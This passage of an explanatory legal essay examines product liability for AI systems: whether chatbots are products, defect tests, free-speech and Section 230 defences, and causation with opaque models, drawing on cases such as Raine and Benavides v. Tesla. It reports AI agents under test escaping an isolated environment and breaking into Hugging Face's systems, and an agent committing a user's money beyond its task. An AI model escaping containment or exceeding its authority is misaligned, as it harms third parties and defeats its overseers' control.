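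OpenAI supported the request to combine the cases, while the claimants in *Raine* and one other case opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court paused all of the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over. A court would normally decide whether ChatGPT can be a product when ruling on those challenges, as the courts did in *Garcia* and *Ameer*. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on the question in these cases. The proceeding's official name does not settle it. The claimants had proposed the name *ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation*.

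Because the cases are coordinated, a ruling by the coordinating judge would apply to all twelve, and the coordination order has already assigned any appeal to one district of the California Court of Appeal. A decision from that court would carry far more weight than the trial court rulings on Snapchat and Uber, which other California judges are free to ignore.

OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

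Legislatures could settle the question. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a proposal that would classify chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

The Australian Consumer Law makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by goods with a safety defect. Its definition of goods includes computer software, as well as gas and electricity, so a claimant does not have to show that software is tangible property. The European Union's 2024 Directive also covers software expressly. In 2016 the Federal Court of Australia applied the Australian definition to video games that the American company Valve supplied by download, although that case was about refunds rather than injuries. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website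 does not download the model, so a company might still argue that it supplied a service that uses software rather than the software itself.

### Is it a mistake to call models products?

Ramakrishnan is open to some form of strict product liability for AI, but he thinks the case for classifying models as products is weaker than many scholars suppose. One of his concerns is that product liability would focus jurors on the finished product, when a model's safety depends in large part on the procedures a company follows to train, test and guard it.

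For example, the patient's best argument may be that the fine-tuner should have tested its model on questions about stopping medicines before releasing it, but California's instruction on the risk-benefit test does not mention this testing. Courts could rewrite such instructions, but Ramakrishnan expects this would make the law complicated and uncertain.

This seems a better reason to keep negligence claims available than to refuse to treat models as products. Claimants commonly bring both kinds of claim, as Garcia did and as the driver's mother did in *Ameer*. The patient could ask the jury to consider the testing under negligence and the model's answers under strict product liability. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that product liability for AI can supplement but not replace ordinary negligence.

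### Free speech and Section 230

Even if a chatbot is a product, the company may argue that federal law protects its output. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In the federal social media litigation, the judge held in 2023 that Section 230 barred some claims, such as those about endless feeds, but not those about parental controls and age checks. The defence is weaker for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the answers, including the advice to stop the tablets.

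In *Garcia*, the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. They argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbot generates, and the judge agreed that the companies could raise their users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output of a language model is speech "at this stage", so the companies could raise the argument again later. Goldman finds this plainly wrong, because strings of words are speech whoever produced them, and he thinks the real difficulty is identifying the speaker. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's analysis cursory on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

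Other judges have been more receptive to the defence. Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users. The court reasoned that expression remains protected even if it has a powerful effect on people.

A company would not be immune even if a chatbot's output counted as speech. People can sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end such a case over statements generated by its AI. The free-speech defence is stronger against claims about what a chatbot told someone than against claims about missing controls, so claimants have another reason to describe their injuries in terms of the app's design.

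### What counts as selling or distributing a model

Commercial distribution includes more than ordinary sales. In *Price v. Shell Oil Co.* (1970), the Supreme Court of California extended strict product liability to companies that lease or lend goods. The Third Restatement includes businesses that give products away to promote something else they sell. A free chatbot can therefore qualify. Character.AI was free but had a paid version for $9.99 a month, so it would probably have met the condition easily. The companies behind the health chatbot probably would too, since each supplies its system to customers for money.

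Other uses of a model fall outside the rule. Ramakrishnan describes five situations in which a developer's carelessness might injure someone without a commercial sale or distribution.

In the first scenario, a developer guards its weights poorly, and an employee steals the model and uses it to kill people. Product liability does not apply because the developer has not distributed the model, but the developer may be liable in negligence. Ramakrishnan compares this scenario to a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court of Florida recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

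A developer might also send a model's weights to a government agency for safety testing without adequate security, and a foreign adversary might steal them on the way. Developers already give governments weights for other reasons. OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried one model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory so that the laboratory could run the model on a supercomputer. Similarly, a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release might give a copy only to an outside tester, whose employee then steals it.

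Open-weight models are harder to classify. Suppose a teenager downloads one and it encourages him to harm himself. If the developer released it to increase demand for something else it sells, a court could treat the release as commercial distribution. If the developer had no commercial purpose, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply. A claimant might therefore have to prove why the developer gave its model away, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

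The remaining situation is internal use. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks and injures the brother. The brother could sue for negligence, but the company never sold or distributed the model.

Courts could close these gaps by widening the meaning of distribution. Ramakrishnan objects that this would extend liability to the wrong people, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects. If releasing a model without a commercial purpose counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on it would also be strictly liable. Courts could create an exception for hobbyists, but each new exception would make the law less predictable.

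The hobbyist example is a good argument against extending the rule to non-commercial releases. It is a weaker argument against extending the rule to internal use, which need not involve a chain of distribution and where a court could limit the rule to businesses. Internal use raises a different problem, because a bakery that builds an oven for its own kitchen is not strictly liable as a seller if the oven burns a visitor. A court that made AI companies strictly liable for the systems they use themselves would have to explain why it treats the bakery differently, or accept a much broader form of strict liability.

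### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. According to the complaint, OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it includes in its public releases.

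This is close to Ramakrishnan's example of internal use, and he cites the incident himself. Even if a model is a product, OpenAI had not sold or distributed these versions to anyone. It sells other models, but those did not carry out the attack. Hugging Face would therefore find it very hard to bring a strict product liability claim. The kind of damage could be another obstacle, because the rule covers physical injury and property damage, while the victim of a break-in may mainly have to pay to investigate it and secure its systems.

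California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, but not for product liability. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Attorney General argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the public as a whole, such as its health or safety. Neither claim requires the state to prove that a model is a product, that it was defective or that OpenAI sold it.

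California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it is being singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Several nonprofit organisations filed a similar case the same month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), they request court orders against the companies rather than compensation for victims.

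Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses, most likely in negligence. The state alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, which would help Hugging Face show breach. But it would first have to establish that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, which is difficult when the loss is purely financial. It would also need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew about the test environment's weaknesses. Even the Attorney General, who can issue subpoenas, complains that OpenAI has so far produced little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

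## What is a defect in a system that is expected to make some errors?

Suppose a court rules that the model behind the health chatbot is a product and that the fine-tuner distributed it. The patient who stopped taking her anticoagulant must still prove that the model was defective, although it usually answers her question correctly and even a very good model makes some mistakes. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) asks how anyone could prove a defect in a "black box" that holds billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. The answer depends largely on the kind of defect she alleges, because she can prove some kinds without explaining the numbers.

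### Identical copies

The manufacturing-defect rule is the strictest and would suit the patient best, but it applies only to a unit that differs from its intended design, and computers copy weights exactly. Every clinic whose app runs on the fine-tuner's model uses the same weights, so she has no better copy to compare hers with.

A few AI failures would still fit the rule. A download might corrupt the model file, or an engineer might load an outdated version or forget the system prompt. The patient would then have used something other than what the company meant to supply. A badly fitted camera on a self-driving car would count too. But these mistakes in delivering a system have nothing to do with what the model learned in training.

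The patient could argue that the court should compare answers instead of copies, but her complaint would still be about the design. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks at random among the more likely words, so the same question can produce different answers. If each answer were a separate unit, hers would resemble the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. But the bottle explodes because the factory failed to carry out the design. Her answer came from a model that was working as built, including the random choice of words, and every copy could have produced it.

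A legislature could change this. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model bill for American states. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) comes close to treating answers as units. Under the bill, harmful outputs "shall be treated as the product of the model", even if nobody foresaw them. However, the bill's test for defects applies to the model, not the output, so the clause is probably meant to stop companies from arguing that a chatbot's text is mere information. The bill also bars the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The fine-tuner would lose that excuse, but the patient would still have to prove a defect.

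### Weighing a safeguard

Most claims over AI systems will therefore allege a design defect, and most courts will weigh the design's risks against its benefits. An invented example shows how this works. A company's chatbot handles 100 million conversations a year, and its answers seriously injure 20 people. A safeguard that checks answers before users see them would reduce the number to 8, at a cost of $16 million a year. If the court values each serious injury at $2 million, the calculation is:

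(20 − 8) × $2 million = $24 million

The safeguard would cost $16 million, or 16 cents per conversation, and prevent $24 million of harm, so a chatbot without it has a design defect. Proving this defect does not require explaining why the model gave any particular answer.

If the company installs the safeguard, 8 people a year still suffer serious injuries, with losses totaling $16 million. Under the risk-utility test, they recover nothing unless they can identify a further improvement that was worth its cost. If a second safeguard would cost $9 million and reduce the injuries from 8 to 5, it would prevent only $6 million of harm, so the company may leave it out. The chatbot then has no design defect, even though the company knows it will injure about 8 people next year.

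Side effects can also change the result. If the original safeguard blocked some urgent advice, causing 5 other serious injuries, its net benefit would fall to $14 million. Omitting the safeguard would then no longer be a defect, and none of the 20 people would recover.

This calculation closely resembles the one in negligence, but the two can differ when a company underestimates a danger. Suppose everything known at release pointed to 2 injuries a year, not 20, and that the safeguard would prevent the same share of them. The safeguard would then have seemed to prevent only $2.4 million of harm, and a careful company might have decided against it. That company would have a good defence in negligence, and probably under the Third Restatement, but it would be liable under *Barker*'s hindsight test.

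### The perfection tax

The 8 people injured despite the safeguard might still try the manufacturing-defect rule, arguing that every dangerous answer the safeguard let through departed from the intended design. If courts agreed, the company would pay Geistfeld's "perfection tax".

He contrasts AI with an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate in response to specific physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway, the airbag has met its specification and has not malfunctioned. Developers usually express an AI system's safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the intended design is the same as a safe result.

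The figures from the example show why this could make people less safe.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries a year | 20 | 8 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $16 million |
| Compensation under the risk-utility test | $24 million, for the 12 preventable injuries | $0 |
| **Total under the risk-utility test** | **$24 million** | **$16 million** |
| Added compensation if every failure of the safeguard is a defect | $0 | $16 million |
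| **Total with the perfection tax** | **$24 million** | **$32 million** |

Under the risk-utility test alone, the company saves $8 million by installing the safeguard, but with the perfection tax it saves $8 million by leaving it out. The incentive to leave it out depends on courts being able to tell which 12 of the 20 injuries the safeguard would have prevented. If courts could not tell and compensated all 20 people, leaving it out would cost $40 million, and the company would install it under either rule.

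Courts may also have a simpler way to avoid the tax. When a court looks for a manufacturing defect in a car's brakes, it compares them with the engineers' drawings, not with their purpose of stopping the car. It could likewise compare a deployed model with the weights and code that the company meant to release. But the manufacturing-defect rule would then almost never apply to trained behaviour.

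### What users expect

Geistfeld proposes returning to the consumer expectations test in section 402A. The court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect if adequately warned of the remaining dangers. Informed consumers don't expect a product to eliminate every risk, so an injury would not by itself prove a defect. In the example, the 8 people would usually lose if the company had told users plainly what could still go wrong.

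The consumer expectations test suits some AI failures better than others. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited it to cases in which jurors can tell from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Jurors probably know enough to say that a health chatbot should not tell someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine without referring them to a clinician, but they can't tell from everyday experience whether 8 serious injuries in 100 million conversations is too many.

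The warning also affects what users expect. The notice in the clinic's app states that the chatbot does not replace medical advice. A patient who reads it learns that she should see a doctor about anything serious, but not that the chatbot might tell her to do something dangerous. If courts accepted such general notices as adequate, companies could cheaply lower users' expectations and leave the product unchanged. Critics have long had a similar objection to the consumer expectations test. As Keating explains in Jotwell, a product can pass because its danger is obvious, whether or not the danger is justified. The more people learn about chatbots' mistakes, the less the test may protect them. The risk-utility test avoids this problem, since a cheap safeguard is worth installing whether or not users know about the danger.

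Warnings are even less use to people who never see them. The cyclist whom the patient hit had no expectations about the patient's chatbot and never read its notice. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which someone made a weapon out of fertiliser. A federal appeals court rejected a claim against the fertiliser company because the claimant could not show that the product was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could instead consider legitimate expectations of safety in general, including those of bystanders, but he doubts that they are eager to change.

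AI developers often have to choose between the interests of users and those of other people. In Ramakrishnan's example, training an open-weight model to refuse to help cause a pandemic would also make it less useful to legitimate biologists. The biologists are the consumers, and they might reasonably expect a model without that restriction. A test for defects based only on their expectations would leave out almost everyone the restriction protects.

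### Can the failure itself be evidence?

The patient might prefer not to identify any specific flaw. The malfunction doctrine, set out in Section 3 of the Third Restatement, allows this if the patient shows that the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The official commentary mainly concerns manufacturing defects but notes that a bad design can occasionally cause the same kind of failure, so the doctrine does not require one copy to differ from the rest.

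The early cases about bottles and steering fit the first condition well, because sound bottles hardly ever explode and sound cars hardly ever swerve into walls on their own. Wrong answers from a chatbot fit it less well, because even a well-designed chatbot gives some. Suppose that two chatbots each handle 100 million conversations, and only one has the safeguard from the example. Together they injure 28 people, but only 12 of those injuries are due to the missing safeguard, and the other 16 would have happened even if both chatbots had it. A jury that knew only that a chatbot had given a dangerous answer would have no good reason to infer a defect.

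The inference of a defect is much stronger when a sound system would almost never fail in that way, as when a self-driving car hits a parked fire engine in daylight or a chatbot encourages a child to harm himself. Keating describes malfunction cases as those in which consumers have "clear and settled expectations of product performance", and he says strict liability applies in them because consumers cannot enforce those expectations through contracts or careful shopping. That reasoning applies to the patient, who had no practical way to compare the error rates of health chatbots. But she would need evidence, perhaps from other companies' test results, that good chatbots almost never tell patients to stop taking anticoagulants.

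Ramakrishnan thinks that two supposedly strict rules, the manufacturing-defect rule and the consumer expectations test, mostly take accidents from which a jury could infer carelessness and make that inference conclusive. If he is right, strict liability helps claimants mainly where the failure already suggests carelessness, and less with the ordinary errors of a generally reliable system.

### Alternative designs for a trained model

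A claimant who cannot rely on the failure alone will usually need to propose a better design. The usual legal examples are physical parts, like the stabilising arms that Barker's experts wanted on the loader. A company building an AI system could have chosen differently at several points.

| Part of the system | Possible alternative | Likely difficulty for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A more specific instruction about stopping medicines | The existing instruction to refer such questions to a clinician already failed |
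| Filter on answers | A second model that blocks advice to stop a medicine | It may also block correct and urgent advice |
| Fine-tuning | More training conversations about anticoagulants | Someone has to train and test the new version |
| Base model | Different data or a different training method | Retraining is expensive and may change unrelated behaviour |

Engineers can put the same 10,000 questions to the old and new versions of the software and count the dangerous answers from each. The jury can then compare error rates, which an expert's drawing of a safer loader could not provide. But the patient would need access to the model and money for the testing.

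Ramakrishnan objects that it often makes little sense to call a model's behaviour its design, because its weights are "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that a system prompt is part of the design, since people write it. But if the harm comes from a hidden tendency in the weights, he thinks asking jurors about "an alternative design" would distract them from his main concern, which is whether the company tested the model enough.

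Sharkey, quoted by Ramakrishnan, argues that a product liability claim can rest on developers' choices, such as how they clean the training data, set hyperparameters (the settings that control training), and test the model. Ramakrishnan calls this "true enough" but thinks product liability will distort the importance of those choices.

Sharkey has the better argument on training data and methods. An engineer may discover a strong alloy by trial and error without fully understanding why it is strong, but using it in an aeroplane is still a design choice. The fine-tuner chose which medical conversations to train on, and the patient can argue that a different, feasible choice would have produced a safer model. Ramakrishnan's objection about testing is harder to answer. A test does not change the model, and it prevents an injury only if the company responds by fixing the model or holding it back.

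In Ramakrishnan's most difficult examples, no better design exists. In one, a company employs people to review suspicious conversations, and a reviewer misses a user who is planning a crime. Different weights would not have made the model safer. In another, a company gives a very useful but dangerous model to a customer who is plainly unfit to handle it, and no known safeguard would prevent misuse. Ramakrishnan notes that courts seldom find a defect without a safer alternative unless the product has very little social value, and a powerful general-purpose model has a lot.

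Claimants could turn to negligence in such cases, but a finding that the design was not defective may defeat that claim too. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), which Ramakrishnan cites, a California appeals court reasoned that a carmaker could not have been negligent in designing a vehicle if the design was not defective. The patient would do better to base her negligence claim on the company's testing or monitoring, which would not depend on the jury's view of the design.

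The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer's conduct part of the definition of a defect. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether people could realistically supervise and stop it, whether the developer had reasonable security and safeguards, and whether it tested the model properly before release. Testing would have to be reasonable in scope, rigour and independence, and the developer would have to repeat it after fine-tuning or other important changes. Following the best practice of the time would not automatically protect the developer.

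This largely answers the objection about testing. But jurors would spend much of the trial on whether the company behaved reasonably, and a claimant who had to prove inadequate testing under the bill would need much the same internal documents as in a negligence case.

### The claims in *Raine*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. They do not allege a manufacturing defect. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed, describes his death as "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of choices about GPT-4o, the model he was using.

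The complaint focuses on instructions that people at OpenAI wrote, so Ramakrishnan's point about weights is less of an obstacle. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when OpenAI released it in 2022. Five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". Another instruction told the model not to encourage self-harm, and the parents argue that the two were irreconcilable. They also allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

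The parents rely on both of California's tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, they argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage him to harm himself. Jurors can judge that without expert help. The parents add that consumers expect safety features to keep working during normal use, but OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

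Under the risk-utility test, the parents' proposed alternative is the rule of refusing that OpenAI had used earlier. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT still refused certain requests involving copyright. It also alleges that OpenAI's detection system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If the parents can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a different design was technically impossible or too expensive.

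OpenAI could still argue that the alternative had serious disadvantages. A flat refusal might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. The clinicians quoted in the complaint instead recommend a reply that explains that the chatbot is not human and directs the user to a crisis line and to people they trust. Automatic shutdowns would also catch people who are not in danger. According to the complaint, the detection system is up to 99.8 percent accurate, but even at that rate it would misclassify 200,000 out of 100 million messages. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a mistake, since an unnecessary crisis-line message harms a user much less than the loss of a conversation that was helping.

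The complaint also gives two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in its account of the facts and February 2025 in its design claim. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so he used a version with the rule only if the later date is correct. The earlier date does not defeat the claim, because an alternative design only has to have been feasible.

In its answer to the lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI emphasises that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. This is a defence to the negligence claims but not, under *Barker*, to the strict liability claim over the design. The test results might still help OpenAI persuade jurors that the risk was small. The company also blames misuse, which is a separate defence.

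In their warning claim, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI failed to disclose the danger of psychological dependency, the limits of its safety features and the special risks to minors. They cite warnings from OpenAI's safety team and outside experts as evidence that these dangers were known or knowable. They argue that they would have prevented or monitored Adam's use if they had known. A warning in the chat window might never have reached them, so they may have to show that OpenAI should have warned parents directly.

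The patient could bring a similar claim about the clinic's app, whose notice did not mention that it might give dangerous advice about medicines. Warnings are cheap, so the company could hardly argue that a better one would have cost too much. But under the Third Restatement, a warning is no substitute for a safer design, and a patient who asks a health chatbot about her tablets is using it in the way its design encourages.

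According to a lawyers' article on Mondaq, the court in *Raine* had not decided duty, defect or causation by early 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco.

### When the system is safer than a person

Companies may answer any of these claims by arguing that their system is safer than the people it replaces. The best evidence for this comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with the record of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82 percent, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death,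 a reduction of 95 percent, which leaves about three. The figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

An independent study also found a smaller but still large benefit. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin. The institute counted a wider range of crashes over an earlier period, so its percentage is not directly comparable with Waymo's. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. Even so, the evidence that they are safer on average is strong.

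Suppose a Waymo car injures a pedestrian in one of the remaining crashes. The average crash rate does not decide her claim, because the risk-utility test compares the car's design with another feasible design for a driverless car, not with a human driver. If an inexpensive software change would have prevented the crash without causing others, the car could be defective even though it is much safer than a human driver. The same is true of the chatbot in the invented example. Even if the telephone advice line it replaced injured 60 people a year, the company should have spent $16 million to prevent 12 of the remaining 20 injuries.

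Crash rates are still important evidence. Ramakrishnan notes that courts already consider a vehicle's overall fatality rate in ordinary negligence cases about car design. Waymo could use its fleet data to show that the pedestrian's proposed change would make the cars brake suddenly and cause more rear-end collisions. In that case, the useful comparison is between the software with and without the change.

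Some scholars, including Geistfeld, proposed well before today's chatbots that courts should judge an automated system by its overall performance and not by a single failure. This would protect a company from paying for crashes that still happen after it has taken every worthwhile precaution. But it could also excuse a known and easily fixed flaw if the rest of the system performed well enough. Under negligence law, by contrast, a driver who carelessly runs a red light is liable even after thirty years of safe driving.

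A car with a good average safety record could also be defective under the consumer expectations test. A passenger who knows that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers would still not expect one to drive into a wall on an empty street, though she might accept that it could fail to avoid a speeding driver who ran a red light. A pedestrian has not chosen to ride in the car or accepted any warning about it, so her claim is better judged by whether Waymo could reasonably have made the car safer for people outside it.

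## How can a claimant prove that an opaque model caused the injury?

Even if the patient persuades a court that the health chatbot's model was defective because the fine-tuner trained it on too few conversations about anticoagulants, she must still prove that this defect caused her stroke. Under the usual test, but-for causation, she must show that she would probably not have had the stroke without the defect. California's jury instructions use a "substantial factor" test instead, but a defect that made no difference normally fails that test too.

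The claimant needs evidence that the fine-tuner's model wrote the advice, that better training would have prevented that advice, and that she would have avoided the stroke if she had kept taking her tablets. The model's opacity mainly makes the second point harder to prove. The first depends on records, and the third depends on medical evidence.

### Which model gave the advice?

The clinic's app stored the conversation, so the patient can prove what the chatbot told her, but the app's record may not identify the model. A deployer can change suppliers, or send simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better one. A supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name. To identify the version that answered her, the patient needs the companies' request logs, with the version number, the system prompt and any documents the chatbot looked up.

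These logs may not exist. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer offering a model through an API can log its use, but that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show which open-weight model the attacker used. Their claim may therefore fail even if they can prove that a particular model was dangerous.

Logs are especially useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A complete log would show the step at which the agent went beyond arranging meetings and committed his money. Yao would make such logs the main evidence in cases about agents, because he thinks research into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet reliable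 enough for courts.

A log records what a system did but not why. In an article for CLM, a trade organisation for claims and litigation professionals, the defence lawyer Frank Ramos imagines a self-driving car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. The engineers can reconstruct the sequence of decisions from the logs and sensor data, but they cannot explain why the car did not stop. Ramos advises companies to record every decision, the inputs behind it and the system's confidence level. Companies can choose whether to do this, so the defendant often decides, before anyone is hurt, how much evidence there will be.

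### Would a better model have given different advice?

Comparing error rates could help the patient prove a defect, and it can also test the link between the training and the advice. Her expert restores the system prompt and the earlier part of her conversation, then puts her question many times to both the version she used and one trained on more conversations about anticoagulants.

Suppose the original model gives dangerous advice 40 times in 10,000 attempts and the corrected model does so 10 times. If the court applies the but-for test literally, the patient wins easily, because the corrected model would almost certainly have given her safe advice. But the original model gives safe advice 9,960 times, so she would almost certainly have received safe advice from that model too if she had asked again. Under the literal test, the court therefore attributes her injury to the defect even though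 it may have been bad luck.

Comparing the two rates is fairer. For every 40 dangerous answers from the original model, the corrected one would still have given 10, so the defect accounts for the other 30, or 75 percent. The patient can therefore show that the defect was probably responsible. If the corrected model had given dangerous advice 25 times, the defect would account for only 15 of the 40, or 37.5 percent, and she would lose.

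Because the software picks words partly at random, a few replays prove very little. At a rate of 40 in 10,000, an expert would have to ask the question about 173 times to have an even chance of seeing the dangerous advice at least once. If the company's engineer asked it 20 times, there would be about a 92 percent chance that all 20 answers were safe. An engineer who had the random numbers from the original conversation might reproduce the exact answer, but companies often do not keep them, and small differences in how servers round their calculations can change the result.

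Silent updates are a bigger obstacle to proof than random sampling. An expert can overcome randomness by repeating the test, but if the fine-tuner has replaced the model and deleted the old weights, testing the new model will not show how often the old one gave dangerous advice. American law requires companies to preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company that has not heard about the patient's stroke has no reason to expect a lawsuit, so her lawyer should write to all three companies quickly.

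Some systems also keep learning from use, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues list among the features of AI that make causation hard to prove. Such a system may have changed by the time an expert examines it. Ramos adds that a company may argue its model was safe when sold and became dangerous only because of what it learned from users.

The patient will probably need an expert even if all the evidence survives. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) describes a New York case in which a woman said a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her Tesla. A federal judge dismissed the case before trial because she had no expert testimony, which he considered necessary for claims about complex software and vehicle controls. The patient would need a software expert to run the replays and a doctor to testify about the stroke.

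### Does opacity defeat proof?

Several legal scholars have expected opacity to cause serious trouble in court. In a 2019 article on automated vehicles, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin predicted disputes over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures" that would be "needlessly contentious and costly". Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that legal tests of intent and causation fail when even a system's creators cannot explain or foresee what it does. Andrew Selbst was more concerned with people who use AI in their work, who cannot easily guard against errors they cannot predict.

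Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that machine learning mostly finds statistical patterns, which need not reflect causes. A vision system may recognise an object in its training images but miss it in new lighting or against a different background. An engineer who looks for the reason behind a mistake may find only a pattern in the data that did not hold in that case.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have never needed to open the "black box" of the human mind. To decide whether an employer was careless in hiring or supervising someone, a court can look at accident rates and the quality of the employer's training. In car design cases, it can look at the manufacturer's policies and decision to release the car.

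This answers the objection well when the question is whether a company was careless or a design was defective, but less completely when the question is causation. Jurors know from experience why people make mistakes, and a driver can testify that he was looking for his phone. A chatbot asked to explain its advice will produce more text, which may not describe how it arrived at the advice. However, an expert can test a model 10,000 times in the same situation, which is impossible with a driver. The patient therefore needs access to the model more than an explanation of it.

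In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that courts can trace an AI system's behaviour to human decisions about its goals, data and deployment. But he lists proving fault inside an opaque model among four problems that existing law has not solved.

Ramos reports that claimants are beginning to argue that opacity is itself a design defect, since the company could have used a simpler model that people can interpret. He thinks a claimant making this argument would not have to prove that the particular decision was wrong. But she would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury. The patient would need evidence that an interpretable model would have given better advice, or that someone would have used its explanations to correct the problem in time. Interpretable models are often less accurate, as Ramos notes, so a company could answer that its patients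 would have been worse off with an interpretable model.

### The recovered data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

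The car had recorded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the claimants it did not have the data. A Tesla engineer's testimony indicated that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its servers.

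In 2024 the claimants retrieved the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. He found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents, and also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

The claimants used the data to make a video for the jury. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) adds that the car detected the stop sign and the edge of the road but did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data was "amazingly helpful" to the company because it proved that an attentive driver would have had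 time to react.

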